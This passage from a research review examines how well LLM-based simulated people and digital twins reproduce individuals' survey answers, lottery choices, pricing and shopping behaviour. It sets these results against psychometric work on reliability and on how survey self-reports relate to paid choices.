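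A study of misinformation produced a similar result. Earlier research had found that asking people to judge a headline's accuracy made them more selective about sharing political news. Peng and colleagues tested this with entertainment headlines on 1,003 participants and their digital twins. They measured how much more willing each group was to share true headlines than false ones, on a six-point scale. The accuracy question widened that gap by 0.61 points among the twins, in line with the earlier research, but by only 0.05 points among the people they represented, which was not statistically significant.

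Leakage is a plausible explanation, but these tests do not prove it. The model received each study's questions together in one prompt, so a question about accuracy could have directly influenced the later answers. The twins also reported stronger emotional changes than people did after writing about gratitude or a loss of control. But they responded less than people did when asked to consider the opposing side of an issue, so they do not overreact to everything in the prompt.

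Twins in Twin-2K-500 also failed to reproduce several of the best-known biases. Textbooks usually explain the correct answer alongside the common mistake, so a model trained on them might give either. Success on a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a twin will respond to something new.

Intuition is not a good substitute for testing. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments. Their average prediction matched the effect among humans, within the prediction's margin of error, in all five experiments, but matched the effect among the twins in only two.

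### Matching an average without knowing who produced it

Even when twins reproduce an experiment's result, they may not show which people's answers produced it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, using 12 comparisons from Twin-2K-500. In one, participants chose between a safe and a risky policy, described in terms of either gains or losses. People are more willing to take the risk when they read about losses. A model can reproduce that shift by giving one answer to everyone who reads about gains and another to everyone who reads about losses.

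To remove the effect of the wording, Wang and colleagues subtract the average for each version from both the human and the simulated answers, and then correlate what is left:

within-condition correlation = correlation of (h − human mean for that version) with (s − simulated mean for that version)

The table gives some of their results. Each effect is the difference between the two versions' averages, divided by the typical spread of answers within a version.

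| What differed between versions | Human effect | Twin effect | Within-condition correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as gains or losses | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
| The same saving on a cheap or an expensive item | 0.967 | 2.223 | 0.009 |
| A doctor's operation succeeded or failed | 0.493 | −0.017 | 0.025 |
| A high or low number shown before an estimate | 0.925 | 0.119 | −0.008 |
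| A ban on German cars in the US or American cars in Germany | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance, or reacting to percentages more than to totals | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 |

For gains and losses, the twins showed an effect close to the human one, but their answers predicted almost nothing about which people took the risk. In the last row, the twins did best at distinguishing individuals, but their overall effect went in the opposite direction from the human one. Across all 12 comparisons, the median correlation was only 0.028. It was low partly because people are themselves inconsistent, and each comparison uses only one or a few answers per person.

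Wang and colleagues then ask how many human participants the twins could replace, a property they call statistical substitutability. They use prediction-powered inference, which corrects the twins' predictions with real answers. A researcher surveys some people, creates twins of them and of many others, and calculates:

estimate = human mean + λ × (mean of the extra twins − mean of the surveyed people's twins)

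The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the twins, to 1. Suppose the people surveyed average 5.0, their twins average 6.0, and the extra twins average 6.2. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 5.2. The twins' answers are a full point too high, but this error cancels out because the estimate adds only the 0.2 difference between the two groups of twins to the surveyed people's average. That difference is useful only if people whose twins score higher tend to score higher themselves.

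The value of the twins therefore depends on the correlation, ρ. With n people surveyed and N extra twins, the most they can reduce the estimate's variance is:

maximum variance reduction = ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N)

With a very large number of extra twins, the proportional reduction in variance approaches ρ², where ρ for an experiment is roughly the within-condition correlation. Even the highest correlation, 0.260, gives a reduction of only 6.7 percent, equivalent to adding about 7 percent more participants. Ten of the 12 comparisons had correlations below 0.10, which limits the reduction to less than 1 percent.

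If a study recruits only 90 percent of its planned participants, digital twins can make up the shortfall only if ρ² exceeds 0.1, which requires a correlation above about 0.316. None of the comparisons reached this level. Wang and colleagues simulated the shortfall 500 times for each comparison, and the twins never made up for the missing people. In smaller studies they occasionally appeared to, up to 17.8 percent of the time for the best comparison, but with just 114 people an estimated correlation can exceed the threshold by chance.

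The twins might have failed because their records had little to do with the tasks. To check this, Wang and colleagues also used a survey where a person's party is directly relevant: 1,056 Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how negatively the other party viewed them. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 was best at telling people apart, with an average within-group correlation of 0.222. Qwen3.8-27B came closer to the average human results but ranked lower on correlation. No model reduced variance by more than 6.9 percent, even with a near-ideal choice of λ. Newer models and more relevant information helped, but not enough to replace many people.

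### Agreement and disagreement with the Stanford study

Park and colleagues at Stanford found similar results on tasks that involve decisions. In their economic games, the simulations did no better than a constant prediction, and on the Twin-2K-500 tasks the twins did worse than one. This agreement is more informative because the Stanford games paid real money, while the Columbia experiments mostly posed hypothetical problems.

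The two projects' results differ on stated answers. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues' simulations achieved about two-thirds of the available improvement over a constant prediction. In an earlier version of the Stanford study, cited by Wang and colleagues, simulations based on interviews and surveys reached 86 percent of retest accuracy, compared with 74 percent for those based on demographics alone. In the mega-study, however, using the full record instead of demographics improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

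The earlier Stanford paper correlated answers across questions, which helps explain its higher correlations but not the difference in accuracy gains. The choice of questions might explain that difference. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and social issues, on which a person's views tend to go together and a two-hour interview is likely to be revealing. The mega-study covers topics such as luxury goods with digital certificates, about which a personality test or a life story reveals little.

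How much harder it is to predict people's behaviour than their survey answers therefore depends on the survey. Behaviour in games looks much harder to predict than answers to the General Social Survey, but it may be no harder to predict than answers to the mega-study's questions.

Park and colleagues also built their simulations from interviews, while the mega-study used questionnaires. Peng and colleagues add that they could not check how far the Stanford interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the data were not public. Park and colleagues have since excluded overlapping questions, which makes overlap a less likely explanation for the difference in results. Testing simulations built from two-hour interviews on the mega-study's questions would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the questions and how much from the information about the person.

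## Predicting recorded choices about risk, prices and laboratory tasks

The Columbia and Stanford teams recruited people and chose the tests themselves. Other researchers check how well a model predicts choices that people made in earlier experiments, in surveys or on shopping sites. This gives them more data and a wider range of behaviour, but often less information about each person.

### How Psych-201 scores a prediction

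*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each record transcribes one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, and every response. In one experiment, participants see strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key for real words and another for invented ones. Other experiments involve lotteries, economic games, moral dilemmas and memory tests.

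The model reads the transcript up to the point where the person responds, and gives each possible response a probability. The score depends only on the probability of what the person actually did:

negative log-likelihood = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual response)

Lower scores are better. Suppose someone can take $5 for certain or gamble, and takes the $5. A model that gave this choice a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gave it 0.5 scores 0.69. A model that gave the gamble a probability of 0.99, leaving 0.01 for the $5, scores 4.61.

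This measure can distinguish between models that have the same accuracy. If 70 out of 100 people take the $5, a model that always predicts the $5 is right 70 percent of the time, whether it gives that choice a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. But its average score is 0.61 in the first case and 1.39 in the second, and lower scores are better. Giving both options a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, which is better than the second case. A model that gives the best option a probability close to 1 for everyone therefore scores badly if many people don't choose it.

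However, a model can score 0.61 without any information about who takes the money. Binz and colleagues compare models with each other, not with a constant baseline or a retest, so their scores do not show how much of a model's accuracy comes from information about individuals. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21 percent. That average is hard to interpret alone because some tasks have two possible answers and others, such as free word association, have thousands.

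### Base models predict people better than assistants do

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions, and the base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, predictions worsened by 0.11 in models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 in models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 in models trained to process images. These differences are notable mainly for their consistency, since even 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

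In the Qwen family, the loss from instruction training has grown:

| Generation | Average loss from instruction training (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Newer assistants trail their own base models by more than older assistants did, but the base models also improved over the same period. This therefore does not show that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

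The loss occurred in every area of psychology that Binz and colleagues examined, and was largest in reasoning and language tasks. They suggest that base models learn human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would help explain hyper-rationality. Overconfidence from post-training is a simpler explanation but not a complete one, because accuracy also fell on the tasks with a fixed set of options. Overconfidence alone would worsen the score but leave the model's most likely answer, and so its accuracy, unchanged.

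Post-training may also make models too generous. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) discusses experiments by Mei and colleagues in which models were more altruistic than the median person in games about sharing money. She thinks this probably comes from training models to be helpful, just as training for honesty may explain why simulated participants know too many facts.

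These results don't show that researchers should build simulated people from base models. Predicting the next response in a transcript is close to what a base model learned to do, whereas answering a questionnaire in character requires following instructions, which post-training teaches. Binz and colleagues also found that post-trained models predicted people even less well in their usual chat format, which is used for most simulated people. They did not test whether a base model given a long interview with someone would match that person's answers to new questions better than a post-trained model would.

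### Why facts about the participant barely helped

Binz and colleagues also tested whether models predict a person's behaviour better when given background information about that person. They put a short mock interview before each transcript, in which the participant gives their age, gender, nationality and education, along with any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers on record. The effect on prediction ranged from d = −0.02 (a very slight loss) to d = 0.02 (a very slight gain). It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

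These facts contain much less information than the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used, and knowing someone's nationality is little help in predicting whether they will take "bunkpunk" for a word. Each transcript also gave the models better evidence, the person's earlier responses in the same session. After someone has made fifty choices between lotteries, their age adds little to what a model can infer about their caution. The result therefore shows that a few background facts add almost nothing once a model has a record of someone performing a task, but it doesn't show that a rich description would be useless for predicting a first choice.

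### Centaur and people in general

Fine-tuning can also improve predictions of behaviour if the training data are human responses. Centaur was fine-tuned on Psych-101, an earlier version of the dataset with about 60,000 participants. Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks that were not in its training data and found an average improvement of d = 0.28. The standard error is 0.10, so the true average is plausibly between about 0.08 and 0.48. The result suggests that some of what Centaur learned about human behaviour carries over to new tasks.

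The model may not have learned anything specific to any individual. In the $5 example, a model that lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.7 for everyone improves its score but still cannot predict who will gamble. Training on thousands of people's responses rewards this kind of improvement, and the same kind of improvement may also explain the gains of Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models in economic games.

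Liang distinguishes three things a language model might represent: a typical person, a whole population, or many different people whom a prompt can select. Simulating a specific person requires the third, but tests of human-likeness often measure the first. Liang points out that a model could get a perfect score on Mei and colleagues' measure by always choosing the most common human action.

Centaur may also adapt to individuals, since its input includes their earlier responses, but its average improvement could instead come from better knowledge of people in general. Researchers could test this by replacing those responses with another participant's and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

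### Lotteries and attitudes to risk

Simple economic models already predict choices between lotteries well. Liang measures their performance by "completeness", which is like the share of headroom gained but uses the best possible prediction from the same information in place of the retest. In several studies she reviews, economic models came close to that limit when predicting how people value lotteries or choose between risky options. Improving a model that is already near the limit requires new information, such as facts about the person choosing. A simulated person has such facts, so in principle it could predict better.

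Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, gender, education, income and city of 1,307 people who had made nine or ten lottery choices each. The models made each choice three times as that person, and the researchers kept the majority answer. They then estimated attitudes to risk with a standard formula for the value, or utility, of receiving an amount x:

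utility of x = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

Someone with r = 0 cares only about the average payout, and someone with a higher r is more risk-averse. The table gives the average estimates.

| City | Participants | People's r | GPT-4o's r | o1-mini's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

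The first Sydney lottery offered 8 for certain or an equal chance of 20 or 0.5, which is worth 10.25 on average. Someone with the average human r of 0.42 would value that gamble at about 7.3 and narrowly prefer the 8, while someone with GPT-4o's r would value it at only 1.7. GPT-4o's error here is the opposite of maximising earnings, because its simulated people give up a lot of expected money to avoid risk. They do so even though the prompt told the model to compare the options' expected values, which should have made it less cautious.

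Song and colleagues conclude that both models are more risk-averse than people. GPT-4o was more risk-averse in every city, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than the participants in Hong Kong, who made up three-quarters of the sample. Writing the prompts for Hong Kong and Nanjing in Chinese made both models' estimates less accurate, although most of the original data from those cities were in Chinese.

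The study provides little evidence about individuals. The formula calculates each person's r from their age, gender, education and income, so two people with the same background get the same value even if their choices differed. Song and colleagues do not report how often a simulated person picked the same lottery as the real one, or whether the lotteries paid real money.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares six models, including the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 people on the same three risk tasks. Each model completed every task 100 times. This can show a model's own attitude to risk, which might carry over into the people it simulates, but not whether the model can reproduce a particular person's choices. The pair of lotteries in Twin-2K-500 allows that test, but the twins all chose the same way.

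### Paying what you want

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, tested predictions about prices with data from 522 Koreans in their thirties. The participants had answered 65 questions about themselves, on topics including income, spending, taste in the arts, and guilt about paying too little. They then said, for a concert and for an art exhibition, whether they would attend at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could pay whatever they wanted, and, if so, how much they would pay. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants stated what they would do with no real money at stake.

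GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 used each person's profile to answer the same questions. In one version, the models answered every question in turn and saw only their own earlier answers. In the other, the researchers replaced those earlier answers with the person's real ones.

The models' accuracy on the second question, whether the person would attend at a price of their choosing, is less impressive when compared with a baseline that always predicts yes. Choi and colleagues do not report this baseline, but their percentages imply that it would be correct for 409 of the 522 people on the concert and 327 on the exhibition.

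| Event | Predicting "yes" for everyone | Models with the profile only | Models that also saw the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 78.4% | 57.3% to 78.5% | 70.5% to 80.8% |
| Exhibition | 62.6% | 62.8% to 67.8% | 65.7% to 76.4% |

With only the profile, no model beat the constant by more than about 5 percentage points, and two of the three did worse than the constant for the concert. The larger improvement for the exhibition came when the models also knew whether the person would attend at the regular price. That answer makes the next one easy to guess, since someone who would pay full price would presumably also attend at a lower price.

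Predicting the exact amount was harder. Models given only the profile were right 4 to 22 percent of the time, and models also given real answers were right 16 to 34 percent of the time. Part of that improvement may not reflect knowledge of individuals either. Qwen's accuracy on the concert rose from 10 to 34 percent while its answers became more concentrated on a few prices, as would happen if it were repeating a popular amount. Choi and colleagues do not report the average error, so an answer slightly too high counts the same as one ten times too high.

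The headline result is that the models were exactly right on every question about both events, including the prices, for fewer than 5 percent of people. This standard is strict, so the result sounds worse than it is.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning, retrieving relevant parts of the profile, or adding examples from similar people brought no consistent improvement. Turning the profiles into life stories made GPT-4o less accurate overall. Choi and colleagues print an instruction for writing these stories that calls for a fictional essay about a woman, although 254 of the participants were men. If they used it for everyone, false information may explain some of the decline.

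### Shopping one click at a time

Online shops record what people do with their own money. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 shoppers who had agreed to data collection. The model is given the current page and the shopper's earlier actions in the session, then predicts the next action. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the shopper's action exactly, including the wording of any search.

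The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted 11.86 percent of actions correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 17.26 percent after fine-tuning on other sessions with model-written explanations of each action. Fine-tuning without the explanations gave 16.67 percent, so most of the improvement came from training on the actions.

The prompted models bought too often, kept shopping when people would have left, and stopped searching too soon. One shopper searched for "tee conector", then corrected the typo to "tee connector" and searched again. The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, but Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect this happens because developers optimise models to complete tasks, and the obvious task in a shop is to buy something. This resembles hyper-rationality because the model is too efficient, though shopping usually has no correct choice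 to compare with.

The models also had to predict whether a session would end in a purchase. They were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the purchases and is usually right when it predicts one. DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, scored 20 percent, and the fine-tuned Qwen scored 34 percent. About 14 percent of all sessions ended in a purchase. If the same was true of the test sessions, predicting a purchase every time would score about 24 percent, higher than DeepSeek-R1.

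These models had no profile of the shopper, so the test mainly measures what they know about shoppers in general. *OPeRA* (2025) provides a smaller set of sessions with shoppers' profiles and the reasons they gave for their actions. Lu and colleagues repeated their test on this dataset, which covers 51 people, and again found that fine-tuning helped. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 35 percent, compared with 21 percent for a prompted GPT-4.1. They kept the test sessions out of the training data but do not say whether they also removed the same shoppers' other sessions, so some of this improvement could come from training on those shoppers' habits.

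### Simulating a whole session

Predicting one action at a time is easier than simulating a whole visit, because the researchers return the model to the shopper's actual path after every mistake. Tang, Mi and colleagues had models complete entire sessions in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), using data from 5,274 real sessions on a large East Asian marketplace. Each shopper's record includes a few personal details and a history averaging 356 clicks and 10 purchases.

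The researchers' own simulator, RecVerse, is a small model that views the pages as screenshots and keeps notes on what the shopper seems to want. They first trained it to imitate real sessions, then rewarded it for making about as many clicks and purchases as the real shopper and for choosing similar kinds of product. The table compares it with four prompted agents. The purchase rate is what retailers call the conversion rate, and the item hit rate is based on exact matches with the products the real shopper chose.

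| Shopper | Purchase rate | Item hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 13.5% | |
| RecAgent, prompted | 64.3% | 8.1% |
| Agent4Rec, prompted | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| OPeRA's method, prompted | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| A/B Agent, prompted | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| RecVerse, trained | 4.9% | 10.5% |

Two of the prompted agents buy far too much and two buy far too little. Agent4Rec has the highest hit rate largely because it interacts with so many products that some are bound to match. A developer who judged agents by hit rate alone would choose one that buys more than twice as often as its principal.

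RecVerse's overall behaviour is closer to people's, but its purchase rate is about a third of theirs. Human judges preferred real sessions to RecVerse's 74 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean they could not tell them apart. Tang and colleagues also found that putting much more weight on the shopper's apparent interests during training raised the hit rate from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, but widened the gap between the simulated and human average session lengths from 0.3 steps to 2.8.

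Other developers have tried to train simulators directly for individual shoppers. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) describes Customer-R1 as a personalised version of an earlier simulator, Shop-R1. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the two had hit rates of 2.0 and 1.8 percent, so personalisation made little difference there.

### What shopping records add

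Participants in a laboratory lottery must choose from options set by the experimenter, while shoppers decide what to look for, compare products over many pages, and often leave without buying anything. An AI delegate that assumes every visit should end in a purchase could spend too much. Shoppers also spend their own money, whereas a laboratory bonus is usually a few dollars from the experimenter.

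But shopping records make it harder to tell why a prediction failed. Lu and colleagues' models read the text and structure of each page but did not see the product photos, which may have influenced the shopper. There is also no retest benchmark, because nobody can rerun a session weeks later to see whether the shopper would make the same choices. People may not repeat their typos and idle clicks, so an accuracy of 17 percent might be far below what is possible or fairly close to it. Tang and colleagues' dataset has almost as many shoppers as sessions, so it cannot show how consistently one person shops across visits.

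## How well people's own survey answers predict their choices

People's choices may be hard to simulate partly because people's descriptions of themselves reveal little about what they do. If so, no model could predict their choices well from those descriptions alone. Psychologists and economists have studied this without language models, by giving the same people questionnaires and tasks and comparing the results.

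### Self-reported risk-taking and risk tasks

One of the most thorough comparisons is by Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, aged 20 to 36, a full day of tests that produced 39 measures of three kinds. For self-report measures, people said how willing they were to take risks, in general or in a situation such as white-water rafting. Behavioural measures came from tasks such as choosing between lotteries, and seven of the eight tasks paid real money. For frequency measures, people reported how much they smoked, drank, gambled and so on.

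The table shows the average correlation between two measures, after adjusting for age, sex and city.

| | Self-report | Behavioural | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frequency | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

If a questionnaire and a task have a correlation of 0.06, one accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. The tasks also barely correlate with each other. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each task, people's average ranks across tasks looked almost random. Only choices between different kinds of lottery correlated much with each other. So even a model given someone's behaviour in one risk task, rather than their survey answers, would often predict their behaviour in another poorly.

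The self-reports agreed with one another more than the tasks did. A single general factor, a tendency that many measures share, accounted for much of what the self-report and frequency measures had in common, but for little or nothing in the tasks. Scores on this factor were also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the first and second scores of 109 people who repeated the tests six months later.

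Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer questionnaires by remembering episodes from their lives, but form preferences on the spot when doing a task, influenced by the task's wording and layout. Other research fits this explanation. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, note that people's measured attitude to risk varies considerably with the method used. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. Tasks showed no such relationship on average, and the results varied widely between tasks.

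### Surveys designed to predict paid choices

The questionnaires in Basel and Berlin were popular general measures, not chosen for their ability to predict those particular tasks. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) looked for questions that do predict paid choices. They studied 409 students at the University of Bonn who had never taken part in an experiment. For each preference, the students answered survey questions and made paid choices in separate sessions a week apart, which made them less likely to make choices just to be consistent with their answers.

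The study covered six preferences: willingness to take risks, patience, trust, altruism, and the tendencies to reward kind and punish unkind treatment. To measure attitudes to risk, for example, the researchers offered students 21 choices between a coin flip for €8 and a certain payment that rose in steps from nothing to €8. The sooner a student switched to the certain payment, the more risk-averse they were.

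People should switch only once, since anyone who prefers a certain €3 to the coin flip should also prefer a certain €4. But 86 of the 409 students switched more than once in at least one of two such lists. Falk and colleagues reduced the effect of this noise by averaging each student's results across the two lists.

They then tested about 30 survey questions for each preference and selected the pair that best predicted the paid choices. The best single predictor was usually a hypothetical version of the experiment. The other question was usually a general self-rating, such as how willing someone is to take risks. Selecting the best of 30 questions can overstate how well they predict choices, so the researchers also tested candidate questions on choices they had not used in the selection. They cite other studies in which the risk self-rating predicted paid lottery choices among a representative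 sample of German adults and in 30 countries.

Survey answers can help predict people's choices, particularly when the question closely resembles the choice. Most answers in a simulated person's prompt are less directly relevant. For example, someone's personality scores and views on government spending are less informative about how they would divide $5 than their answer to "How would you divide $5?"

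### Hypothetical bias

People may answer inaccurately even when a question describes the choice exactly. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would pay or give and what they do when real money is at stake. For example, people can make a good impression by saying they would give a stranger $2, without having to part with the money.

Hypothetical bias can affect everyone equally or some people more than others. Suppose three people say they would give $1, $2 and $3, and actually give $0, $1 and $2. Their answers correlate perfectly with what they gave (r = 1), but a delegate that followed those answers would give away twice as much of their money as they did. If they instead gave $1, $0 and $2, the total would be the same, but the correlation would fall to 0.5 because the second person overstated her generosity more than the others did.

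In the published version of *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that survey measures can contain extra error because they are hypothetical. Their hypothetical questions still predicted paid choices, which suggests that hypothetical bias preserves many of the differences between people. However, they selected questions by how well a regression on the answers explained the paid choices, and a regression can correct for a bias that everyone shares. If everyone overstates their giving by $1, the regression subtracts $1. A language model prompted with only one person's hypothetical answers has no data from which to learn this correction.

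Real money affects how much people share more than it affects their choices between sooner and later payments. A developer could therefore rely more on hypothetical answers when simulating patience than when simulating generosity.

### Why tasks often fail to distinguish between people

People also choose differently when they repeat a task, which limits how well anything can predict a single choice. Researchers use a reliability score, usually between 0 and 1, to measure how consistent people are. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains why a task can produce the same average effect in every experiment and still score low on reliability.

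Their examples include the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters. Most people are slower when the word spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue letters. One large project reproduced this effect in every laboratory that tried. But when Hedge and colleagues tested two groups of students twice, three weeks apart, the reliability of each student's slowdown was only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other. The formula shows how this is possible:

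reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between people is how much they truly differ. Variance between sessions comes from changes that affect the whole group, such as everyone getting faster with practice, and error variance comes from unsystematic changes in individuals.

Suppose the task slows people by 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 between people and 20 from error, and no change between sessions. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so reliability is 400 ÷ (400 + 400), or 0.5. If people differed more, with a standard deviation of 40, the same error would give a reliability of 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 400), or 0.8. Experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone similarly because the average effect is easier to detect, but these tasks are worse for measuring differences between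 people.

Across the seven tasks, the reliability of the main measures ranged from 0 to 0.82, compared with 0.70 to 0.91 for an impulsivity questionnaire that the same students completed. Many of the bias experiments in Twin-2K-500 also come from research designed to detect an average effect, so the choice of test may partly explain why a twin fails to predict who shows a bias.

Studies with more measures have found a similar difference between questionnaires and tasks. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks related to self-control and other mental abilities, and 150 of them repeated everything within four months. *Large-scale analysis of test–retest reliabilities of self-regulation measures* (Enkavi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2019) presents the full analysis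 of these retests and reports average reliabilities of 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. In the study of risk-taking, the six-month retest correlations averaged 0.68 for self-reports and 0.46 for tasks.

Individual measures vary a lot around these averages. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which covered 358 measures of risk preference, found that stability differed within each kind of measure as well as between kinds. Economic games may be more reliable than the average task. *EMOTICOM*, a set of psychological tests, has reliabilities of 0.71 for the size of offers in an ultimatum game, 0.64 for how often people "steal" in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.70 for choices between sooner and later rewards. In the Stanford games, people's own earlier choices predicted their later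 ones somewhat better than the sample mean did.

Researchers can also make tasks more reliable. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows, with data from more than 250 people, that reliability rises with the number of trials, though measuring a stable trait may require more than one session. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* obtained reliable individual scores from fewer than 100 trials per task, using redesigned versions of the Stroop and similar tasks.

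Estimates of reliability also depend on the method of analysis. In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, reliability appeared poor with standard scores, but was good to excellent in almost all the same tasks with a statistical model that separates trial-to-trial noise from stable differences between people. A single low reliability estimate therefore doesn't show that people lack stable tendencies.

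### What noise does to a correlation

Noise makes two measures look less related than they are. Psychologists call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between a generosity questionnaire and giving in a dictator game is 0.4. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the game 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.25. Averaging four rounds per person could raise the game's reliability to 0.8, provided that the rounds measure the same tendency and their errors are independent. The observed correlation would then be 0.32 with the same people and questionnaire.

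Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. In the study of risk-taking, where the average reliabilities were 0.68 and 0.46, this correction raises the average correlation from 0.06 to about 0.11. The estimate is rough because it uses averages, but Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap between self-reports and tasks remained. With these reliabilities, two measures of exactly the same trait would have an observed correlation of about 0.56, so noise alone cannot explain a correlation of 0.06.

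The correction is unreliable when the tasks are very noisy. It inflated some correlations so much that Frey and colleagues did not use the corrected figures for further analysis. In Hedge and colleagues' data from about 100 students, it raised the correlation between two measures of self-restraint from 0.52 to 0.90, but the correlation between slowdowns in the Stroop task and in a similar task with arrows only from 0.14 to 0.25. Hedge and colleagues present these figures to illustrate how much reliability matters, not as firm estimates.

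The same formula shows how much of the gap between survey and behavioural fidelity could come from noise. Suppose a simulation's predictions contain no random error, and their true correlation with people's stable tendencies is 0.5 in both surveys and tasks. With reliabilities of 0.68 for surveys and 0.46 for tasks, the observed correlations would be 0.41 and 0.34. The simulation would appear nearly a fifth worse at predicting what people do in tasks, even though it captured their stable tendencies equally well in both.

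That disadvantage doesn't fully explain the gap between the General Social Survey and the games in the Stanford study, because the gap remains after adjusting for how consistently people respond.

### Behaviour outside the laboratory

The behaviour discussed so far has mostly been choices in laboratory tasks, which may not be the choices a principal cares about. In the table above, people's reports of how often they smoked, drank and took other risks were more closely related to their questionnaire answers (0.13) than to their behaviour in the tasks (0.03).

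Eisenberg and colleagues found a larger difference. They used either the questionnaires or the tasks to predict eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, obesity and a measure of income and life milestones. Among people left out of the training data, questionnaires explained an average of 10 percent of the variation and tasks explained 1 percent. At best, questionnaires explained 29 percent and tasks 6 percent.

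Eisenberg and colleagues combined the tasks into five broader scores. These scores were reliable on the retest but still predicted very little, so noise in the individual tasks doesn't explain the poor predictions. They suggest that the tasks may measure abilities that have little bearing on these outcomes, or may be too artificial to reflect everyday behaviour.

The questionnaires had an advantage because participants reported the outcomes themselves. Someone who wants to seem responsible might understate both her impulsiveness and her drinking, making the two seem more closely related than they are. She might also call herself impulsive because she knows she drinks heavily, so the questionnaire would partly record the behaviour it is supposed to predict. That would be a problem for a theory of impulsiveness, but less of a problem for a simulation, where the answer only has to help predict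 the behaviour.

Neither study tested whether people who give more in a dictator game are also more generous in everyday life. Falk and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures of preferences such as altruism and trust predicted charitable giving, financial decisions and health. But a relationship detectable in a large sample may still be too weak to predict what one person will do.

How a delegate should be tested therefore depends on its job. A simulation that predicts someone's lottery choices badly might still be useful for deciding whether they would want a risky holiday, because their description of themselves may be quite informative about that. For a delegate that bargains over money with strangers, the ultimatum game is closer to the job than a questionnaire about risky hobbies.

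### Two explanations for the missed choices

Simulations based on surveys may fail to predict people's choices because surveys contain little information about those choices. The weak relationship between self-reports and risk tasks supports this explanation. So does Eisenberg and colleagues' finding that questionnaire scores could not be predicted from tasks, or task scores from questionnaires. If this is the main reason, a better model given the same survey answers would not help much.

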